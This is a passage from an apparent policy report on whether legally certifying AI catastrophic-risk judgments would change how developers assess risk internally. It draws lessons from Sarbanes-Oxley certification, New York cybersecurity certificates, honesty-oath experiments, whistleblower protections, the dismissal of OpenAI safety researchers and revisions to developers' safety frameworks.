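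The longer statement has a mixed effect on legal exposure. It contains many more facts, any of which could be wrong. If the team made an arithmetic error and the average was really 1.2%, the company has published a false number and does not meet its own standard. After a catastrophe, a victim's lawyer could also read the jury the sentence in which the company admitted that the risk might be as high as 2%.

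The longer statement discloses both omissions that caused trouble in the invented case. If its facts are right, the company probably would not violate SB 53 or be liable under section 11, whereas with the specimen sentence it probably would. A company that keeps good records should prefer the longer statement. An officer who can't find out how many tests her staff finished shouldn't sign either version.

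### What an outside verifier would sign

Under the FRONTIER Act, the lead partner of an outside verifier would sign both a certificate and an opinion. In the certificate, the partner would vouch that the verifier's own report "is accurate and does not omit any material information".

The certificate has no qualifying phrase such as "to the best of my knowledge". In the invented case, the certificate would be false if the verifier's report did not mention the unfinished test, even if the model was safe. But the bill forbids only knowing misrepresentations and omissions by verifiers, so a partner who did not know about the test would not have broken that rule.

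The developer would have 14 days before the opinion to describe what it has done, or intends to do, about the verifier's recommendations. A favorable opinion could therefore depend partly on the developer's promises.

The opinion could also depend on which probability the verifier uses when weighing the model's benefits against its catastrophic risk. Suppose the model in the invented case has expected benefits of $2 billion a year and the catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. The expected loss is $1 billion at the team's best estimate of 0.1%, so the model passes, but $5.5 billion at the team's average of 0.55%, so it fails. Two honest partners could therefore sign opposite opinions after reading the same file.

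The verifier would have to report within seven days if one of its earlier findings no longer held or its recommended fixes were no longer adequate. If it determined that the model's failure to meet the standard posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter within 72 hours to the commerce secretary, who could suspend the model's use.

The seven days start when the verifier makes its determination, not when it receives the new information. A verifier that took three months to decide what a jailbreak meant would still be on time if it reported within a week of deciding. The longer statement above has a similar weakness, because the company decides when its average estimate has reached 1%.

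The bill does not require the certificate or the opinion to include a probability, so the Commerce Department could receive a correctly signed opinion that the risk is acceptable without knowing whether the partner was thinking of 0.1% or 2%. The department could fix this without another act of Congress by requiring a stated probability range, because the bill directs it to set minimum requirements for these assessments.

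## Whether certification changes how developers assess risk internally

Lawmakers who ask for a certificate usually hope it will make the company more careful before something goes wrong, while courts look at it afterward. An officer who has to sign "In our judgment, this model poses no unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm" might order another month of testing, but she might also ask her staff to stop putting their doubts in writing.

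No AI law in force requires this certification, so there is no direct evidence of how it would affect a developer. Most of the indirect evidence comes from other fields, especially company accounts, which American executives have had to certify since 2002.

### What could change inside a company

A certificate could affect a company in at least five ways, and some of them look very different from outside.

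| Effect | What changes inside | What an outsider may see |
|---|---|---|
| More careful inquiry | Staff finish more tests and find more problems | A company whose models seem to be getting worse |
| Lower-level sign-off | Team leaders certify their own parts to the officer | A stack of signatures, whether or not anyone checked |
| More cautious conclusions | The same results lead to a higher stated risk | A model that seems more dangerous than the last one |
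| Avoiding damaging knowledge | Staff skip awkward tests or object only in conversation | A file with no dissent in it |
| Public silence | Lawyers cut voluntary statements about risk | A company with apparently nothing to report |

This makes simple counts hard to interpret. Corrections by American companies to their published accounts rose to roughly 1,800 in 2006, then fell by more than half. The rise could mean that the accounts had become worse, or that people had started checking them.

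### What executives sign under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

In June 2002, days after WorldCom admitted hiding expenses, the SEC ordered the chief executives and finance chiefs of 947 large companies to swear that their recent reports were accurate, or explain under oath why they couldn't. The next month, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which made certification a permanent requirement for public companies, though these certificates are signed rather than sworn.

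Section 302 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires a company's chief executive and chief financial officer to certify each annual and quarterly report. They state that they have read it, that to their knowledge it contains no material falsehood or misleading omission, and that the accounts fairly present the company's finances. They also take responsibility for the internal controls that bring important information to them, and must have evaluated those controls and told the auditors about serious weaknesses.

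Section 906 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires another certificate and adds criminal penalties. An officer who certifies a report knowing that it does not meet the section's requirements faces up to 10 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. If the officer does so willfully, the maximum is 20 years and $5 million.

The part about controls is probably the most useful for AI. An officer who signed a similar certification would have to vouch for how test results and objections reach her, so she could hardly defend herself by saying that nobody told her about them.

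### The acquittal of Richard Scrushy

HealthSouth, a chain of rehabilitation hospitals based in Alabama, overstated its earnings by about $2.7 billion. Its founder and chief executive, Richard Scrushy, became the first chief executive to stand trial for false certification under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Five former finance chiefs who had pleaded guilty testified against him. His lawyers argued that the finance chiefs had run the fraud without telling him and were lying to get shorter sentences. In June 2005 the jury acquitted him on all 36 counts.

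The certificate didn't stop Scrushy from claiming ignorance, although one of the finance chiefs, Weston Smith, had pleaded guilty to false certification. An Alabama judge later held Scrushy liable for $2.88 billion in a shareholder lawsuit, where the standard of proof was lower.

The HealthSouth case also offers some evidence of how certification affects a company internally. According to the SEC's 2003 complaint, senior officers went to Scrushy in mid-2002, worried about the sworn statements due that August. He allegedly agreed to stop insisting on inflated earnings in the future. If so, the approaching deadline led people to confront a fraud that had gone on for years. But the company's officers signed anyway, with the old falsehoods still in the accounts.

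### What studies of the certificates found

Researchers first looked at share prices, reasoning that investors would react if they learned something new from the oaths ordered in 2002. Chang, Chen and colleagues, in *CEOs'/CFOs' Swearing by the Numbers* (2006), found that companies gained value when their officers swore to the accounts. Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem, in *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?* (2007), found no significant reaction. Beverly Hirtle, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, found gains among the 42 bank holding companies that the order covered. Banks are hard for outsiders to value, so investors may have learned more from their oaths.

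Investors reacted more clearly to bad news that the new rules brought out. Beneish, Billings and Hodder, in *Internal Control Weaknesses and Information Uncertainty* (2008), examined 330 companies that disclosed weak controls under section 302. Their shares fell by an average of 1.8% relative to what the market would predict. Those companies had told investors something new, which suggests that certification led them to examine their controls, or at least to be more candid about them.

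Companies' accounts also became more cautious. In *Did Conservatism in Financial Reporting Increase after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act?*, Lobo and Zhou (2006) found that after the Act, companies made less use of their discretion to raise reported profits and recognized losses faster than gains.

After 2002, companies seem to have inflated their reported profits less through accounting judgments and more through business decisions, such as cutting research or offering discounts to bring sales forward. Cohen, Dey and Lys (2008) found this shift in a study of more than 8,000 companies, *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods*. An executive could truthfully certify the resulting accounts. An AI developer under similar pressure might report its test results honestly but choose easier tests.

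Certification did not end misleading accounts either. *Earnings Quality* (Dichev, Graham and colleagues, 2013) surveyed 169 finance chiefs of public companies, who estimated that about a fifth of companies misrepresented their earnings in any given period, typically by about 10% of earnings per share. These are guesses about other companies, but finance chiefs know how earnings figures are produced.

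There is much less evidence on lower-level sign-off. Many companies responded to the act by having divisional managers certify their own figures to the chief executive, although the act does not require it. This can make managers look harder at numbers they would otherwise have passed along, but bad news can also get lost at each step. If a warning has to go through six people, each with a 90% chance of passing it on, it reaches the top only 53% of the time.

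### Why certification is hard to separate from the other reforms

The same act created a new regulator for auditors, restricted what else auditors could sell to their clients, strengthened audit committees and protected whistleblowers. It also required managers to report on internal controls, and outside auditors later had to check those reports at larger companies. Arthur Andersen, the auditor of both Enron and WorldCom, collapsed in the same year. Any of these could have made companies more cautious in their accounting, as could the fear of a scandal like Enron's.

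The SEC's order covered only companies with more than $1.2 billion in revenue, but smaller companies soon had to sign certificates too, because section 906 took effect on July 30, two weeks before most of the sworn statements were due. This weakens the natural experiment of comparing companies just above and just below the revenue line.

Coates and Srinivasan reviewed more than 120 papers for *SOX after Ten Years* (2014) and concluded that research could not establish the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's net effect. Isolating the effect of certification alone is even harder. The act as a whole probably made reporting more careful, and certification may well have contributed, but nobody can say how much.

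### New York's cybersecurity certificates

Since 2018, New York has required a certificate closer to an AI safety judgment. Banks, insurers and other companies licensed by its Department of Financial Services must certify each year that they comply with the state's cybersecurity rules, which require them to assess their own risks.

The department has penalized several companies for improper certificates. The brokerage National Securities paid $3 million in 2021, and the cruise company Carnival paid $5 million in 2022. Robinhood's cryptocurrency business paid $30 million that year in a settlement that also covered its anti-money-laundering controls. The most relevant case for AI may be EyeMed, a vision insurer that paid $4.5 million after hackers got into an email account. The department found that EyeMed had certified its compliance without doing an adequate risk assessment.

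These cases show that a company can sign for years without doing the security work it certifies. They are not enough to estimate how often this happens, because the department tends to look closely after a breach, and companies that fixed their security before signing do not appear in settlements.

The department changed the form in 2023. A company that did not materially comply now files an acknowledgment instead, which identifies the rules it broke and gives a timetable for fixing the problems. The highest-ranking executive and the head of information security both sign, and the company must keep its supporting records for five years. An officer who finds a gap the week before the deadline can therefore report it truthfully.

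The New York Legislature put the RAISE Act's office inside this department. Developers will have to renew their disclosure statements every two years, and if the office ever adds a signed judgment about risk to the form, the department already has a model for it. The acknowledgment would be worth copying, because an AI officer who can choose only between signing "no unreasonable risk" and not releasing the model is under much more pressure to sign.

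### Whether signing makes people more honest

In 2012, Shu, Mazar and colleagues published *Signing at the Beginning Makes Ethics Salient*, which became one of the best-known papers on honesty. In one experiment, people were paid for the number of puzzles they reported solving. Of those who signed an honesty statement at the top of the form, 37% exaggerated, compared with 79% of those who signed at the bottom. The paper also reported that, in a field experiment on 13,488 car insurance policies, customers who signed at the top reported driving about 10% more miles than those who signed at the bottom, which would have raised their premiums.

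Several government agencies adopted the idea. But in 2020 the same researchers, with two new colleagues, reported that five related experiments with 4,559 people and a direct repeat of the puzzle experiment with 1,235 found no effect. In 2021 the blog Data Colada showed that the insurance data were fabricated. The recorded mileages were spread almost evenly between 0 and 50,000, whereas real mileages cluster around typical distances, with a few much higher. The journal retracted the paper that September.

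The retracted paper mostly compared places to sign, so its retraction doesn't show that oaths don't work, though it is sometimes read that way. Later experiments that tested the effect of taking an oath are more encouraging. *Truth Telling Under Oath* (Jacquemet, Luchini and colleagues, 2019) found that an oath halved the number of falsehoods when the instructions called a lie a lie, and had a weaker effect when the wording was neutral. Zickfeld and colleagues (2024) tested 21 oaths on 21,506 people playing a tax game for money. Ten increased honest payment, by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points, and the best nearly halved evasion. The others had no clear effect, and experts did poorly at predicting which would work best.

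Everyone in these experiments knew the truth and had to decide whether to lie about it for a small sum. An AI officer often does not know the truth, so having to sign would also need to make her think harder about the risk. Lerner and Tetlock reviewed experiments on whether accountability has this effect in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999). People reasoned more carefully when they knew in advance that they would have to justify their method to a well-informed audience whose views they did not know. When they had already made up their minds, having to justify themselves mostly made them better at defending the decision.

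There is a good argument for telling the officer before testing starts that she will have to sign a certificate, and for asking her to explain how she reached her judgment. If she first sees the certificate the day before release, she is more likely to produce a good defense of the release.

### Whether liability makes people stop writing things down

A company's candid records may be used against it in court. In 2014, federal regulators investigating faulty ignition switches at General Motors published a 2008 company presentation that advised employees how to write about safety problems. It listed 69 words to avoid, including "defect", "deathtrap" and "catastrophic", and suggested replacing "defect" with "does not perform to design". GM's compensation fund later linked the switches to 124 deaths. The presentation may not have delayed the recall, but an engineer who is told not to write "dangerous"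 will find it harder to warn senior managers.

Security breaches provide broader evidence, since AI developers have similar incidents and hire similar lawyers. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods interviewed more than 60 people, including lawyers, insurers and investigators, for *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023). They found that lawyers who feared lawsuits often took charge of breach investigations to keep the findings confidential. Some told investigators not to write a final report or not to recommend improvements, and withheld the results from the company's own security staff. The company therefore knew less about its weaknesses than it could have.

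The effect of liability on voluntary disclosure is less clear. *Shareholder Litigation and Changes in Disclosure Behavior* (Rogers and Van Buskirk, 2009) found that companies in 827 shareholder lawsuits told investors less afterward. Bourveau, Lou and Wang (2018) found that companies disclosed more when states made one kind of shareholder lawsuit harder to bring. But Houston, Lin and colleagues (2019) found that companies disclosed less, especially bad news, after a court ruling made securities fraud suits harder to win. One explanation is that companies have a reason to reveal bad news early if they could be sued for hiding it, and a reason not to make forecasts if they could be sued over them.

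Protecting companies that admit problems seems to encourage candor if they also face a real chance of getting caught. In *Coerced Confessions* (2008), Short and Toffel studied an American program that reduced penalties for companies that reported their own environmental violations. Companies were more likely to report if regulators had recently taken enforcement action against them, and also if they had immunity for what they reported.

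### Whether SB 53 rewards silence

Some worry that SB 53's ban on misleading statements rewards silence, and the law's defenders reply that the reports it requires limit that silence. Both can be right, because the reports do not replace what companies would have said voluntarily.

Some of that silence would be welcome. The public loses nothing if a legal department deletes "our models are perfectly safe" because nobody can support the claim, but it does lose something if the department also deletes an honest warning.

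The defenders' reply also depends on the required documents being informative. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) examines developers' responses to AB 2013, another California law, which requires them to describe their training data. Google published one brief statement for all of its generative AI services, from advertising to YouTube. In it, Google acknowledged that its datasets may include copyrighted material, which most readers probably already assumed. SB 53 requires more specific information, including the results of risk assessments, but a developer that wanted to reveal as little as possible could still summarize months of testing in a paragraph.

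The largest developers have not visibly stopped discussing risk for fear of SB 53. In 2026 they published long system cards, and Anthropic warned of human extinction in its share offering. But securities law requires companies to disclose serious risks in an offering, and nobody can count the statements companies decided not to make.

### Who can report a misleading statement

If certification discourages written dissent, the remaining check is an employee willing to tell the authorities. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* describes two tiers of protection for such employees. Any employee is protected when reporting a suspected violation of the law to the government, and a misleading risk statement is a violation. Only "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, are protected when they report a catastrophic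 danger that breaks no law.

Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, objects that this definition excludes most staff and that the threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries is too high. These limits are a serious problem for someone who simply thinks a model is dangerous. They matter less for false certificates. An engineer outside the safety team who knows that the company never ran a test it claims to have run can report the false statement without proving anything about deaths.

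An employee who is punished for reporting has a claim under SB 53 only if she had "reasonable cause" to believe that the company broke the law. LawAI notes that she needs only good faith to use the company's anonymous channel. Someone who reports an honest but poorly founded suspicion could therefore use the channel properly and still have no claim if her manager finds out and punishes her.

The penalties for retaliating against whistleblowers are also small. LawAI puts the state's fine at up to $10,000 per violation, although the employee can also sue. A developer that misleads the public faces a fine of up to $1 million, so on fines alone it would be cheaper to retaliate against an employee who might expose a misleading statement than to be fined for the statement. Luskin contrasts SB 53 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which gives whistleblowers back pay with interest and restores their seniority.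 SB 53 does not spell out such remedies.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

On October 8, 2026, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed the week before published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's safety oversight bodies. They wrote that the way OpenAI handled their dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak and work as they used to. The three had done much of the work that a certifying officer would rely on. Jasmine Wang had co-led OpenAI's program on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough. Tomek Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator, in its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Mikita Balesni had worked on tests of whether models behave as intended.

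OpenAI replied the next day that an investigation had found the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). The company did not say which policies the researchers had broken or how.

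The researchers deny acting outside their jobs. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. The letter describes policies that OpenAI was still developing during the investigation. Balesni was negotiating commitments with other companies to keep models' reasoning readable. He says senior leaders knew of the work and that he removed sensitive details before sharing documents. Wang had permission to use an executive's email for recruiting. She says she asked IT to remove her access when she no longer needed it, and that she told the executive within minutes of accidentally opening a sensitive message. All three deny leaking to the press.

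Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing the policies and the investigation's findings. A company can have good reasons to dismiss someone, including a safety researcher, for mishandling confidential material. But whoever is right, staff will take fewer risks if they don't know what is allowed, as Korbak and colleagues point out. Some of their former colleagues may now write less down or call METR less often, although the letter offers no direct evidence of that.

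The letter does not accuse OpenAI of making a false statement about risk, so it does not test SB 53's whistleblower rules, but it does reveal a gap in them. SB 53 protects reports to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, and METR is none of these. An employee who told an outside evaluator that a risk report was misleading might have no protection under SB 53, even though the evaluator would be among the people best able to check.

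### What has changed at AI developers since January 2026

The clearest change in 2026 is in developers' paperwork. Anthropic now has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. Zhu (2026) notes in *Silent Revision* that the framework commits Anthropic to explaining any material change within 30 days, in almost the same words as SB 53. Its changelog describes four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, but Anthropic has withdrawn the first three from its portal, so readers can't check the changelog against them.

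Zhu also compared successive versions of developers' safety frameworks, tracing 710 commitments. Three-quarters of the traced changes weakened or removed a commitment. When developers described their revisions, they did not clearly identify 64% of the material changes, or 30% if a vague mention of the general subject counts as identifying a change. They left out 70% of weakenings, compared with 52% of strengthenings.

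SB 53 could make this worse, because a developer can be penalized for breaking its own framework, and the easiest way to avoid that is to promise less. Zhu's figures cannot show that this has happened, since some of the revisions came before the law. An AI system also did the initial coding, and Zhu was the only person who checked it. Still, the figures show why a certificate of compliance with a framework should identify the version and list what has changed.

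There is even less evidence about what happens inside companies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), published just before SB 53 took effect, scored the developers' frameworks on internal governance. The median score for a dedicated executive risk officer was 0%, and only OpenAI and the South Korean company Naver scored above 25% for a board risk committee. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) found that outside evaluators mostly tested particular capabilities and safeguards, with little sign that anyone independent checked whether companies followed their frameworks. Compared with these baselines, it would be a real change if developers appointed risk officers and internal auditors over the next two years, but SB 53 would be only one possible cause. The Hugging Face attack, the lawsuits that followed and Anthropic's share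 offering all gave companies reasons to be more careful in the same year.

Regulators also have trouble seeing how developers assess risk internally. In the complaint over the Hugging Face attack, the California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas mainly with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. If so, the state has little evidence of how OpenAI's staff reached their judgments about risk.

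### Which findings apply to AI

The evidence on lawyers and written records probably applies most directly to AI developers. They already face lawsuits, and their safety staff use chat messages and shared documents that a court could order the companies to produce. The New York cases are also a good guide because they involve companies certifying their own assessments of uncertain digital risks. They suggest that some AI developers would sign without an adequate assessment unless someone checked.

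The Sarbanes-Oxley studies apply less well to AI risk. A finance chief who exaggerates profits will often have to explain a cash shortage within a few years, while an AI officer who understates a small risk will probably never be found out. Auditors also check company accounts against standards that AI risk assessment lacks. I expect certification to do less for AI risk assessments than it did for accounts, unless it comes with audits and protection for dissenters.

 

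### How to measure the effect

Comparing developers that certify with those that don't would be difficult because there are so few developers. If a regulator randomly chose three of eight to sign certificates, there would be only 56 ways to choose them, so even the clearest possible result would turn up by chance once in 56 tries. Large companies also differ in too many other ways for anyone to be confident that certification caused a difference between them.

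An experiment inside companies would have a better chance of detecting an effect, since each developer runs many safety evaluations. Several developers could choose half of their evaluations at random and tell those team leaders before testing began that they would have to sign a certificate with real legal consequences. An outside body would plant a serious error in a copy of each evaluation's results, such as a failed test recorded as a pass, and check whether the team caught it before signing off. If certification raised the share of errors caught from 40% to 60%, the researchers would need about 100 evaluations in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. They would have to remove any planted errors the teams missed before the company relied on the results.

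The researchers should also record how many planned tests each team finished and its risk estimate. A team that finished the same tests and caught the same errors but gave higher estimates would have become more cautious without becoming better informed.

To measure dissent, the outside body could interview team members confidentially and compare their answers with what they had written in the file. If the certified teams had as many objections as the others but wrote fewer of them down, the certificate would have made the files a less accurate record of dissent without changing anyone's mind about the model.
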